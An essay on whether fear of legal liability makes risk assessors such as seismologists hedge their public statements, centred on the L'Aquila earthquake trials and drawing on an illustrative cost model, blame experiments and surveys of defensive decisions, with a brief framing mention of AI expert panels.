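# Whether Fear of Liability Makes Risk Assessors Vague, and What Follows for AI Panels

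## The L'Aquila prosecution and the question it raised

A risk assessor is a person or body, such as a seismologist, weather forecaster, doctor or auditor, whose job is to state how likely or how severe a harm is. Someone else usually decides how to act on the assessment. After a disaster, prosecutors or injured people may re-examine what the assessor said, and an assessor who expects this has a reason to choose words with a possible court case in mind. Lawyers and scientists disagree about how much this affects what assessors say in practice, and in particular whether it makes public statements of risk vague. The disagreement also matters for expert panels on artificial intelligence, which could publish a probability of catastrophe and might then be held responsible for it.

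Much of the argument starts from a case in L'Aquila, in central Italy. On 22 October 2012 a court there convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter for what they had said about earthquake risk six days before an earthquake killed 309 people. Appeal judges cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. News reports often described the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Mackinnon (2014) opened with seven men who had "faced jail for failing to predict" it, and gave the real accusation, that they had negligently played down the risk, only in the next paragraph.

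### The swarm and the meeting of 31 March 2009

Small earthquakes began to shake the area around L'Aquila in December 2008. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, a law-review account of the trials, counts about fifty in January, at least sixty in February and more than a hundred in March. This was a swarm, the seismologists' term for a series of earthquakes that are close together and mostly of similar size. The strongest so far, of magnitude 4.1, struck on the afternoon of 30 March.

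By then a local man, Giampaolo Giuliani, had alarmed many residents by claiming that his measurements of radon gas coming out of the ground pointed to a strong earthquake soon. l'Unità (2010) published an intercepted telephone call of 12 March in which an aide told Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, that Giuliani was forecasting a devastating earthquake for that night and that people in the city were very anxious. Bertolaso replied that he would report Giuliani for raising a false alarm. On 30 March the regional civil protection office said in a press release that it expected no further shocks, a claim that no seismologist could have supported.

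The national department then called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, its scientific advisory body, for the following day. Enzo Boschi, president of the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology, received his summons by fax at about 7:30 p.m., less than 24 hours before the meeting. In its letter to the scientists, the department asked for a careful examination of the scientific and civil protection aspects of the swarm, but in its press release it promised to give the people of Abruzzo all the information that the scientific community had. The trial court reproduced both documents in its written reasons (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012), and the difference between advising officials and informing residents became one of the main issues in the trial.

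Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the department's technical and operational branch, opened the meeting at 18:30. The scientists present were Boschi; Franco Barberi, a volcanologist and the commission's acting president; Giulio Selvaggi, who directed the National Earthquake Centre; Claudio Eva, a geophysicist from Genoa; and two earthquake engineers, Gian Michele Calvi and Mauro Dolce. The mayor and the regional councillor for civil protection also attended.

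Boschi said that large earthquakes in the area recur every two to three thousand years. He called a shock like the one that wrecked the city in 1703 improbable in the short term, "even if it cannot be excluded absolutely". Eva said that nobody could state that a seismic area would have no earthquakes. Barberi and Boschi also made firmer remarks. Barberi called it very improbable that magnitudes would grow within the same swarm, and said that the sequence "does not foretell anything", although it drew attention to a zone where a large earthquake would come sooner or later. Boschi said he would rule out the swarm being a prelude to something else.

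People choose their words differently after a disaster, and the participants signed the official minutes on the afternoon of 6 April, hours after the earthquake. Boschi later dismissed the minutes as irrelevant because of this timing, the news site Blitz Quotidiano reported. But Lorella Salvatori, a geologist who took notes for the department, had typed a draft on 1 April and e-mailed it to her superiors the next day. Her draft includes Boschi's sentence about 1703, and at the trial she confirmed that he had used those words. He therefore hedged before the earthquake and before anyone had prosecuted a member of the commission. Fear of the L'Aquila verdict cannot explain his wording, though he may still have worried about blame in general, since negligent manslaughter was already a crime in Italy.

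Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist with the civil protection service of the neighbouring region of Molise, attended as an observer and thought the scientists were too confident. He understood them to be saying that further shocks would stay at around magnitude 4. Afterwards he telephoned his director and told him that a week earlier the same reasoning would have put the maximum at 2.8, the magnitude of the largest shock up to then. If a magnitude 5 came next week, he asked, what would they know about it? His director gave investigators the same account of the call in February 2010, but that was after the earthquake, so hindsight may have affected both men's memories.

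### What residents heard

Local television broadcast four interviews connected with the meeting. Barberi gave a cautious one, telling the reporter that swarms mostly die out and very rarely turn into something more serious, but that this did not allow the commission to say a stronger shock was mathematically impossible. The mayor, Massimo Cialente, repeated that nobody can predict earthquakes and added that there should be absolutely no risk to the structure of buildings.

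One of De Bernardinis's two interviews decided the case. He gave it to the local station TV Uno a few minutes before the meeting started, and mentioned in it that the scientists would be assessing the swarm that day. "There is no danger," he said, adding that the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable because the ground was continuously discharging energy. When the reporter suggested a good glass of wine in the meantime, De Bernardinis recommended a Montepulciano. Residents who saw the interview on television had no easy way to know that it had taken place before the meeting. According to Crispi, he did not correct himself at the press conference afterwards.

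The idea of a helpful discharge of energy is wrong because a few hundred small shocks cannot use up what a large one would release. The energy of an earthquake grows about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so a shock of magnitude 6.3 releases roughly two thousand times as much as one of magnitude 4.1. Witnesses disagreed about whether the scientists had endorsed the idea. Barberi raised it in the meeting as something he had heard the head of the department tell the press, and asked his colleagues for their opinion. Salvatori testified that they then discussed the swarm without addressing the idea. Daniela Stati, the regional councillor, testified that one of the experts had stated the idea and that no one had objected.

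On the night of 5 April two more shocks struck, at 22:48 and 00:39. Crispi puts both at magnitude 4. Families in L'Aquila had a long-standing custom, passed from parents to children, of leaving the house after a strong shock in case a stronger one followed. That night some of them stayed in. *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi* (Ciccozzi, 2014), an anthropologist's account of the case, argues that they had absorbed the reassurance about the discharge of energy and so no longer saw the two shocks as a warning. The main earthquake came at 03:32. It killed 309 people, injured about 1,600 and left about 80,000 homeless.

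### The charge and the three rulings

Prosecutors charged all seven men with negligent manslaughter and negligent injury. They named 37 of the dead and five of the injured, and alleged that the defendants' conduct alone had induced these people to stay indoors. The alleged conduct was assessing the risk in an "approximate, generic and ineffective" way and giving officials and residents incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. Prosecutors did not claim that the commission should have foreseen the earthquake of 6 April, but they listed Boschi's sentence about 1703 among the faulty statements, including the part where he declined to rule out a large shock.

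The trial took 31 hearings before a single judge, Marco Billi. He sentenced each of the seven defendants to six years in prison. Labsus' *Oltre il rischio sismico* (2016) also records a ban from public office and an obligation to pay the victims' families up to 450,000 euros. None of the defendants went to prison, because Italian courts do not enforce such a sentence before the appeal, as DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial* (2014) explained. Billi held that all seven had spoken to the public. He found that the commission had followed a communication strategy that the head of the department had set in advance, and had addressed its advice "directly to the population" and not to the department. *The dark side of risk and crisis communication* (Scolobig, 2015) quotes this passage of the judgment. Billi attributed De Bernardinis's interview to the whole commission because its content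 matched what the members had said at their meeting. According to Physics World, he also wrote that the scientists had taken a "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's "media operation".

Billi then went through the victims one by one, relying mostly on relatives' testimony. He found that the defendants' words had kept 29 of the dead and four of the injured at home, and he found no such link for the other eight dead and one injured. He supported these findings with a general law taken from the theory of social representations, which social psychologists use to explain how a community makes sense of events through shared ideas. The defence argued that adults decide for themselves whether to leave their house, and that a free decision breaks the chain of causation. Billi answered that the residents had only seemed to decide freely, because their information was incomplete and untrue.

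On 10 November 2014, the appeal court's three judges acquitted the six scientists on the ground that no crime had taken place. They held that the meeting of 31 March met none of the legal criteria for a session of the Major Risks Commission, so the seven could not be treated as one body with a common duty to inform the public. That left only De Bernardinis's interview as a ground for conviction. The judges cut his sentence to two years and suspended it, and Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reported that they acquitted him over 16 of the 29 deaths and convicted him over the other 13. They kept part of Billi's conclusion on causation, but based it on generalisations from common experience about how people behave instead of the theory from social psychology. The public prosecutor, Romolo Como, had expected lighter sentences and complained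 that the ruling put all the blame on De Bernardinis and the civil protection service.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal matters, upheld both results. Crispi dates the decision to 19 November 2015, but Cartlidge (2015), writing on 20 November in *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*, reported that the court delivered it that day. Amato, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, cite the written judgment as no. 12478, dated 24 March 2016.

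The Court of Cassation's reasoning on causation could apply to almost any public statement of risk. Italian lawyers speak of "psychic causality" when one person's statement leads a listener to form a belief or intention and then act on it. The defence wanted to confine this to intentional crimes and to accomplices, but the court refused and set out a two-step test. A judge must first find a generalisation, which need only be statistical, about how people usually respond to a message of that kind, and then check it against the individual case. For L'Aquila this meant asking of each victim whether they had found the message reassuring, whether they had stayed indoors because of it, and whether they would still have been outside at 03:32 if they had gone out. Under this test, a speaker can be a legal cause of a death even though the person who died made their own decision.

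A judge acquitted Bertolaso, who had asked for the meeting, in a separate trial in September 2016. Prosecutors had asked for three years in prison, after twice asking to drop the case (AGI, 2016). L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reported that in July 2024 judges refused compensation to the families of students who had died, and treated the students as having been incautious. These judges also found that the evidence did not support the idea that any of the experts except De Bernardinis had set out to calm the population. Faulting people for staying in bed is hard to reconcile with the criminal rulings in spirit, if not in law, because the criminal judges had found that an official's words kept people there.

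### Kinds of legal exposure

Legal exposure is the chance of being prosecuted, sued or penalised over a risk statement, or over the failure to make one, and the L'Aquila case shows that it can take several forms. Criminal exposure is the threat of conviction in a case brought by the state, with prison or a fine as the penalty. Civil exposure is the threat of having to pay damages to people who were harmed. In Italy, one trial can cover both. In the L'Aquila manslaughter trial, 68 civil parties joined the case, including the city, and 53 of them claimed against the Prime Minister's office as well as the seven men. Regulatory exposure comes from a supervisor or professional body that can fine an assessor, withdraw a licence or bar someone from practice. The 2012 sentence included a ban from public office, which had a similar effect on a career, though a criminal court imposed it.

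These threats do not all fall on the same person. An employer or insurer can often pay damages on an individual's behalf, but the convicted person must serve any prison sentence. Prosecution can also do great harm to people who are eventually acquitted. The six scientists spent two years under a six-year sentence and another year waiting for the final ruling. In *Noi scienziati siamo stati usati io la gente non l'avrei rassicurata* (Caporale 2014), Boschi said that a nightmare had finally ended.

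### The question, and five kinds of statement

Critics of the 2012 verdict predicted that it would silence scientists or drive them into empty phrases. Others doubt that liability affects wording much, since scientists hedge for many reasons. The L'Aquila case alone cannot settle this. The wording at issue came before the prosecution, and Billi, the trial judge, thought it was meant to calm people, whereas an assessor who feared liability would be trying to protect himself. Billi also punished vagueness itself when he agreed that the commission's assessment had been generic, so a cautious reader of his judgment might have concluded that vague language was dangerous too.

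When a judge sent Boschi to trial in 2011, he said in an interview that Blitz Quotidiano summarised that Italy records several hundred shocks a year, and that scientists who wanted to escape every consequence would have to raise the alarm each time. Fear of liability could therefore push an assessor towards saying too much as well as too little, so the word "vague" doesn't cover all its possible effects.

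In an invented example, a seismologist is watching an earthquake swarm near a town. She concludes that the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 20 kilometres over the next seven days is about 1 in 500, compared with about 1 in 50,000 in an ordinary week. She has at least five ways to handle this in public.

| Kind of statement | What she tells the public | How it compares with what she believes |
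|---|---|---|
| Explicit probability | "The chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 20 kilometres in the next seven days is about 1 in 500." | The same, as a number for a defined event and period |
| Calibrated hedge | "A large earthquake this week is very unlikely, but far more likely than in a normal week. Our estimate could be several times too high or too low." | The same, with the size of her uncertainty in words |
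| Defensive vagueness | "Nobody can predict earthquakes, and we can never exclude a large one." | True, but less informative than her belief, so as to avoid blame |
| Over-warning | "A large earthquake is probably imminent." | Stronger than her belief, so that nobody can accuse her of missing one |
| Silence | She declines to comment. | Residents learn nothing of it |

Over-warning means overstating the risk, not giving cautious advice. A mayor could reasonably tell people to sleep outdoors when the odds of an earthquake are 1 in 500, if the houses are weak and the weather is mild. The seismologist need not exaggerate the odds for the mayor to do this. If she does, she will be wrong in most weeks, and residents may stop listening.

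De Bernardinis's "there is no danger" does not fit anywhere in the table. It was false reassurance, a statement less alarming than the evidence allows. An assessor who fears prosecution for a missed disaster has little reason to say this, and after 2012 even less. People who approve of his conviction can still worry about the trial's effect on everyone else, partly because a penalty aimed at false reassurance may also discourage honest statements that a risk is low.

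### Why the wording alone does not settle the matter

Boschi said something close to "a large earthquake is unlikely but cannot be excluded". A geologist without a forecasting model might know only that most swarms die out and that a few precede something worse. If he says this sentence, it is a rough but calibrated hedge, because it conveys nearly everything he knows, including that he cannot be more exact. The seismologist in the example knows that the risk has risen a hundredfold. If she says the same sentence because a lawyer has told her never to give a figure, it is defensive vagueness.

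A risk assessor might also leave out a figure because she thinks residents would panic, or because her institute has always described risk in words. The public would be just as badly informed, but liability would not be the cause, so a law protecting her from lawsuits would not change what she said. Anyone who blames liability for a vague statement has to show that the speaker believed something more precise and why she withheld it.

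One way to find out is to compare what assessors privately believed with what they said in public. Drafts, e-mails, the output of forecasting models and confidential surveys can reveal their private beliefs. The L'Aquila record permits a partial comparison. Taken at face value, Boschi's interval of two to three thousand years between large earthquakes implies a chance of very roughly 1 in 130,000 in any given week, if they occur at a constant rate. He also said at the meeting that he would exclude the swarm as a prelude. Someone who believed both things would naturally call a large shock improbable without ruling it out. On this evidence his hedge was honest, though he may have been too quick to dismiss the swarm.

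His later statements express greater concern. In a letter of September 2009, quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, he called it absurd that anyone could think he had excluded strong shocks in Abruzzo, and complained that the meeting had not discussed what to do despite the region's very high seismic hazard. But he wrote this five months after the earthquake, when he had good reason to remember being worried, so Salvatori's draft is the better guide to what he thought in March. Such records may become less revealing, however, because prosecutors at L'Aquila used draft minutes and investigators had been intercepting the department's telephone calls. An assessor who has learned from this may become guarded in private too, and then comparing private and public statements will show no gap even where fear has made both vague.

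The other approach is to compare wording before and after a change in the law or in how courts apply it. This requires a similar group of assessors whose legal position stayed the same, because a prosecution usually follows a disaster, and the disaster itself changes how scientists and governments work. Italian earthquake forecasting did change after 2012, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to the verdict and how much to the earthquake. The acquittals offer some help in separating the two. If fear of prosecution had made Italian scientists vague, their statements should have become less informative after October 2012 and recovered, at least in part, after the appeal court cleared the six in November 2014.

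## The case that fear of liability makes risk statements vague

On the day of the L'Aquila verdict, Roger Musson of the British Geological Survey told the news agency AFP that it would have "a chilling effect not just for seismologists but for science" and that people would be "very cautious about giving an opinion" (*Italy quake verdict puts all science on trial*, 2012). Lawyers speak of a chilling effect when a penalty discourages lawful speech along with the conduct it was meant to stop. A court can cause this without forbidding honest risk statements. An assessor who cannot tell which statements judges will punish has a reason to avoid any that they might, and the easiest way to do that is to say less.

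### What scientists predicted after the verdict

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the manslaughter verdict for the seismology trial in Italy*, a collection of comments for journalists, Musson also warned that scientists would be "less free in speaking out". Malcolm Sperrin, a medical physicist at the Royal Berkshire Hospital, came closest to predicting vagueness. He argued that if courts punish scientists for predictions that turn out wrong, science will be "restricted to certainties only". For a risk assessor, this would mean falling back on statements such as "nobody can predict earthquakes".

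Most of the others predicted that scientists would stay silent. Bill McGuire of University College London thought that governments would be unable to persuade any scientist to sit on a natural hazards panel, and that people would die as a result. Sandy Steacy of the University of Ulster asked who would serve on one when a mistake could lead to a manslaughter conviction. The Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences feared that scientists would become "afraid to give expert opinion for fear of prosecution or reprisal". *The impact of earthquakes on making science public* (Nerlich, 2012), published three days after the verdict, quoted that passage and also reported a worry that officials would issue many more earthquake warnings as a precaution. Critics of the verdict rarely distinguished silence or extra warnings from vagueness.

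Willy Aspinall, professor of natural hazards and risk science at the University of Bristol, was more concerned with the law itself. In 2011 he had published "Check your legal position before advising others" in *Nature*. After the verdict he wrote to fellow volcanologists on an e-mail list. In *L'Aquila verdict*, he explained that, as he understood it, an article of the Italian penal code equates a public official's failure to prevent an event with causing it. He urged scientists to find out how exposed they were under such laws, whether they had a viable defence, and how they could indemnify themselves. He expected the case to influence scientists' willingness to advise in foreign countries, and perhaps in their own.

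Aspinall was writing before the trial judge published his reasons, and he left open whether the article applied to natural disasters. If he was right about the article, an Italian official with a duty to act would gain little from silence, because a court could punish that too. The official would have to say something, and would want it to be hard to use against him.

Anna Scolobig, then at ETH Zurich, developed the argument furthest, though she applied it mainly to emergency managers. She argued that when an official's main aim is to avoid personal liability, this can clash with protecting vulnerable communities and with being open about how decisions are made. People who fear blame may also not report their own mistakes and near misses, she wrote, so their organisations do not learn from them. But she described over-warning rather than vagueness. Emergency managers in Italy issued more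 false weather and flood alerts, which several researchers attributed to a rise in legal cases. These managers issued an alert whenever a measurement passed an automatic threshold, instead of using their own judgement. Such alerts are similar to vague statements in that residents cannot tell from them how likely the forecaster thinks a flood is.

### A model of the assessor's personal costs

A small illustrative model can show when fear of blame would make an assessor vague and when it would make her do something else. The figures are invented, and the arbitrary units cover everything unpleasant that might happen to her, from prison to bad press.

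Suppose she believes that a disaster will strike next week with probability *p*. She can publish that low number, raise an alarm, or say something vague. If she publishes the number and the disaster happens, people treat the number as a mistake and she pays a penalty *M*. If she raises an alarm and nothing happens, she pays *F*. If she is vague and the disaster happens, she pays *V*. She also pays a small cost *d* for vagueness whatever happens, because people find her unhelpful. Her expected costs are:

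- explicit probability: *p* × *M*
- alarm: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- vague statement: *p* × *V* + *d*

Suppose *p* = 0.01, *M* = 1000, *F* = 5, *V* = 200 and *d* = 1. Her expected loss is 0.01 × 1000 = 10 if she gives the explicit number, 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 if she raises the alarm, and 0.01 × 200 + 1 = 3 if she makes the vague statement. If she cares only about herself, she will be vague, although the number would have told the public most. She would also lose less by raising an alarm she is 99% sure will prove false than by giving the number.

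| Change to the example | Explicit probability | Alarm | Vague statement | Cheapest for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.95 | 3 | Vague statement |
| People blame vagueness as much as the number (*V* = 1000) | 10 | 4.95 | 11 | Alarm |
| The penalty for the number falls to that for vagueness (*M* = 200) | 2 | 4.95 | 3 | Explicit probability |
| The disaster is ten times less likely (*p* = 0.001) | 1 | 4.995 | 1.2 | Explicit probability |

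An assessor benefits from being vague only if courts and the public blame a vague statement less than a number that looks wrong afterwards. If they blame both equally, the vague statement always leaves her exactly *d* worse off than the number. She then raises the alarm if the shared penalty is 1000 and publishes the number if it is 200. With the other figures as in the first row, she switches from being vague to over-warning once *V* rises above 395. A court that punishes vagueness could therefore get more false alarms and no more explicit probabilities.

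The last row matters for very rare disasters. With these penalties, giving the number carries a lower expected penalty than being vague when the chance of disaster falls below 1 in 800, because she is so unlikely to incur *M*. The seismologist watching a swarm in the earlier example put the chance at 1 in 500. Her expected penalty would be 2 for giving the number and 1.4 for being vague, so she would still have a slight reason to be vague. But a rarer disaster may also be larger and carry a heavier penalty, which would push her back towards vagueness.

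The model leaves out the option of saying nothing. An unpaid adviser may lose nothing by declining an invitation to a panel, while each of the other choices would expose her to some loss. This may be why so many scientists in 2012 predicted refusals to serve. A salaried official with a duty to warn cannot decline so easily. The model also assumes that the assessor is entirely selfish. If she cares about the residents, she will also consider the harm that an empty statement or a false alarm does to them, and if she cares enough, she will publish the number despite the risk to herself.

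### Whether people blame a vague statement less

The argument depends on *V* being smaller than *M*, so it would help to know how people react when an "unlikely" disaster happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, tested this with an invented volcano. In their first experiment, 291 people recruited online read that the volcano was erupting and that a volcanologist had estimated the chance of lava flowing as far as 3.5 kilometres. Each participant saw the estimate as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or in both forms, in one order or the other. They rated how much they trusted the volcanologist and how knowledgeable he or she seemed, then did so again after learning that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 kilometres.

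The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but least with the number alone and most with the word alone. Participants also judged the number to be the least incorrect prediction and the word the most incorrect. The volcanologist lost more credibility with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with "20% likelihood". In two further experiments, Jenkins and colleagues found that ranges did as well as single figures. If lost credibility is the penalty, *V* is larger than *M*, which is the opposite of what the model requires, and a selfish assessor should publish the number.

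One explanation is that many people take "unlikely" to mean "will not happen". In earlier experiments, participants saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond anything on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant a chance of zero. Bruce Malamud of King's College London, commenting on L'Aquila to the Science Media Centre, similarly called "improbable" an unfortunate translation of a small probability because some people hear it as "never".

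But an assessor who wants to avoid blame can use a vague phrase other than "unlikely", such as "we can never exclude a large earthquake", which draws attention to the possibility that it will happen. The volcano experiment by Jenkins and colleagues did not test such a phrase, which might protect a speaker much better than "unlikely" did. The experiment also measured trust and perceived expertise rather than blame, and a juror or a bereaved relative deciding whether to punish someone may react differently. Jenkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) that measured blame directly. Participants blamed a forecaster less for a terrorist attack if the forecast had given a range of probabilities instead of a single percentage. This suggests that some imprecision can protect an assessor, but a range is still an explicit probability, and it isn't defensive if it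 reflects her real uncertainty.

The L'Aquila rulings offer little support for the idea that courts are more lenient towards people who hedge. At trial, the scientists who had hedged received the same sentence as De Bernardinis, and the appeal judges acquitted them for reasons other than their hedging.

### Surveys of defensive decisions

Surveys of public officials provide some evidence that people put their own protection first at work. For *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a decision as defensive when someone passes over the best option for the organisation and chooses one that protects them from possible negative consequences, then asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component".

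On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten decisions had been defensive. Eighty per cent admitted to at least one, and 17% said that at least half had been defensive. One manager described giving a job to an internal applicant under pressure from superiors, though fairly confident that an outside candidate would do it better. Another had kept a senior manager on the team to avoid a confrontation, and parts of the service had stalled for 16 months as a result. These managers resemble the assessor in the model, who knows which statement would serve the public best but makes a different one.

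The figures may not hold for the whole administration, which has about 20,000 managers. Invitations went to section heads, who were supposed to pass them down through six levels of management, and the researchers estimated that between 1,500 and 2,700 people received one. They suspected that the true rate was higher than reported, because superiors who feared embarrassing answers had not passed invitations on and because managers under-report their own defensive decisions. That is plausible, but managers who were unhappy with how their organisation made decisions may also have been more likely to answer, which would raise the reported rate.

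The managers' reasons are a bigger problem for the argument about liability. Of 298 examples of defensive decisions, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to superiors. Artinger and colleagues concluded that most managers, unlike most physicians, did not see legal consequences as an important driver. Defensive decisions were more closely associated with how a team dealt with failure. Managers reported fewer of them if their team responded to an error by looking for its cause instead of for someone to blame (a correlation of −0.31). However, both answers came from the same questionnaire, and a manager who decides defensively for some other reason may also judge the team harshly. The researchers said it would take an experiment to clarify what causes what.

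Later surveys have the same weakness. Artinger and other colleagues asked employees of another large German public administration, which they did not name, whether they felt able to speak freely at work (psychological safety) and how open and humble their leaders were. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) points out that the researchers wrote in their abstract as if these things changed the number of defensive decisions, although their hypotheses concerned only correlations. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) reports a smaller survey, of 144 financial managers in German municipalities and federal agencies. It found no significant direct relationship between managers' motivation to serve the public and their defensive decisions. A sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect, but the result does not support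 the hope that dedicated officials will resist the pressure by themselves.

Liability may still matter to people who assess disasters. An Italian seismologist in 2012 had just seen colleagues sentenced to prison, whereas a manager settling a personnel dispute has little legal exposure. The surveys make it believable that officials would choose words to protect themselves, but they cover managers' decisions about staff and services, so they don't measure how often forecasters publish statements that differ from what they believe.

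### How far the predictions can be trusted

Most of the scientists who predicted a chilling effect in October 2012 did so within days of the verdict, before any adviser could have written much under its influence. Many were also defending people they respected, which gave them a reason to stress the harm the convictions would do. Musson said of the convicted scientists, "these are people I know". Their comments are still some evidence, because they were partly describing how they expected to react themselves, but what people say in the week of a shock only weakly predicts how they will word a routine bulletin two years later.

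Most of them worked in Britain, where their own legal exposure was small. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Science Media Centre that he did not think such an outcome possible in the UK unless advice was demonstrably grossly negligent or wilfully malicious, and he saw no threat to the work of the government's advisory committees. A British government code quoted on the website Understanding Uncertainty describes legal proceedings against individual members of advisory bodies as "very exceptional". EARTH Magazine's *Be prepared* reported that most American scientists could count on the backing of their institutions. If such people became vague anyway, they would be responding to an imagined penalty, and a change in the law might not reassure them.

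David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, came closer than most to describing an actual change in behaviour. He said that the verdict would "chill anyone who gives scientific advice" and drew up rules for himself, which Nerlich reproduced. He would give advice only if he was confident that he or a trusted professional would communicate it according to a plan. He would also stay off social media on the subject and make sure he had indemnity. These rules might lead him to advise less often, but he also resolved to word his advice so that it acknowledged uncertainty without reassuring people prematurely or causing unreasonable concern, which is closer to a calibrated hedge than to defensive vagueness.

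Other commentators thought the case should make advisers speak more plainly. The Engineer's *L'Aquila convictions focus attention on advisors' role* told engineers who advise local government to do so "loudly and clearly", and to go public if officials ignored them. While the trial was still under way, Popular Science's *Should Scientists Be Held Legally Responsible for Their Results?* (2012) warned that a conviction might make future panellists reluctant to offer any opinion. But it also compared L'Aquila with the British authorities' reassurances about mad cow disease, and concluded that researchers should see the benefit of declaring their uncertainty. An assessor who took that lesson would expect to be punished for false reassurance, and so would have a reason to be more explicit about how much she did not know.

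Claims that behaviour had changed are harder to find. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, published the year after the verdict, said that the case was already significantly affecting how scientists dealt with the authorities. But scientists can change how they deal with officials, for example by asking for a written remit, without changing how they word a forecast. Scolobig, who took the danger seriously, wrote in 2015 that researchers had paid little attention to how the allocation of responsibility affects communication.

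Scientists still feared liability in March 2021, when GNS Science, which monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, was facing charges over the eruption of Whakaari. The volcanologist Jan Lindsay called it a nervous time for her profession, and wrote in *So hard to know when volcanoes will blow* that she did not want fear of litigation to "quell the genuine attempts" of volcano scientists to communicate hazard and risk. She did not report that any colleague had started to say less, and she welcomed the trial as a chance to think about how scientists could communicate better.

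## The case that hedging has other causes and offers little legal protection

There are good reasons to doubt both assumptions behind predictions of a chilling effect: that scientists would speak more precisely if they didn't fear being taken to court, and that vague statements would protect them there. Scientists hedge, and even play down what they expect, on subjects that no court is likely to examine. And an assessor who ends up in court may find a vague statement harder to defend than a numerical estimate.

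### Hedging without a legal threat

In the 1980s and 1990s, geologists and palaeontologists argued about whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. They were not going to be sued for being wrong, and no industry had money at stake, yet some resisted the idea partly because it was so dramatic. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote in 1982 that a colleague faced with a catastrophic explanation would probably favour a hypothesis that fitted the data and satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

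Most of Brysse and colleagues' evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the projected range. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as the IPCC's first report, which predicted more warming than followed. They also say they had only a few projections to check and that the low forecasts could have other explanations. A forecast that turns out too low also isn't necessarily vague, because a scientist can publish an exact figure that is too small.

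Still, fear of liability does not easily explain why these errors were understatements. The L'Aquila prosecutors charged people with playing down a risk, so a scientist who feared the same treatment should lean towards alarm. Fear of being sued over a false alarm, for example by hotel owners who lost a season's bookings, could produce understatement, but critics of the L'Aquila verdict were worried about prosecutions for missed disasters.

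Scientists sometimes give no number because they have no reliable way of working one out. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, new observations showed parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than existing models had simulated. The report's writers considered publishing estimates from several simpler methods, but these were new and had not been peer reviewed. They left out any future speeding up of the ice and projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat about the omission. Several of them later told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Other scientists objected that readers would expect a smaller rise than was likely.

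Consensus may also have contributed. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres, and Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups writing a joint assessment avoid drama more than their members do when working alone. A member who expects two metres can block a text that rules it out, but can't easily persuade everyone else to sign one that predicts it. However, the higher estimates came after the report and used newer research, so timing may explain part of the difference.

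There is clearer evidence that experts hedge to protect their reputations than that they hedge for fear of liability. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned in a press release that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". No one had threatened to sue, but a NASA spokesman said that the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

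Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in a 2009 interview for the study that scientists' best guesses for many future climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report", which he explained by the danger of crying wolf too often. If he was right, something close to defensive vagueness occurred without any court being involved. But this was one man's impression, and nobody checked it against drafts or private estimates.

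Volcanologists worry about false alarms too. In 1976, officials in Guadeloupe evacuated 73,000 people for nine months because of activity at the volcano La Soufrière, which then did not erupt. A later analysis found the evacuation reasonable given what scientists knew, but some volcanologists at the time considered it a failure. *Scientists' views about lay perceptions of volcanic hazard and risk* (Donovan, Eiser and Sparks, 2014) argues that anxiety about the public's reaction is likely to affect when scientists issue warnings. The study surveyed 95 volcanologists from 25 countries and asked, among other things, whether unnecessary warnings do more harm than good. It bases its argument about anxiety on past crises, not on a comparison of warnings issued by anxious and relaxed scientists.

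Politics can change the wording as well. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and they may weaken a sentence after the scientists have finished it. Bretton, Gottsmann and Christie (2018), in *Hazard communication by volcanologists*, reviewed earlier research and found signs that volcanic alert levels depend on more than the state of the volcano. Scientists may raise the alert less often when many people live nearby, or when they want to avoid public concern and a slow tourist season.

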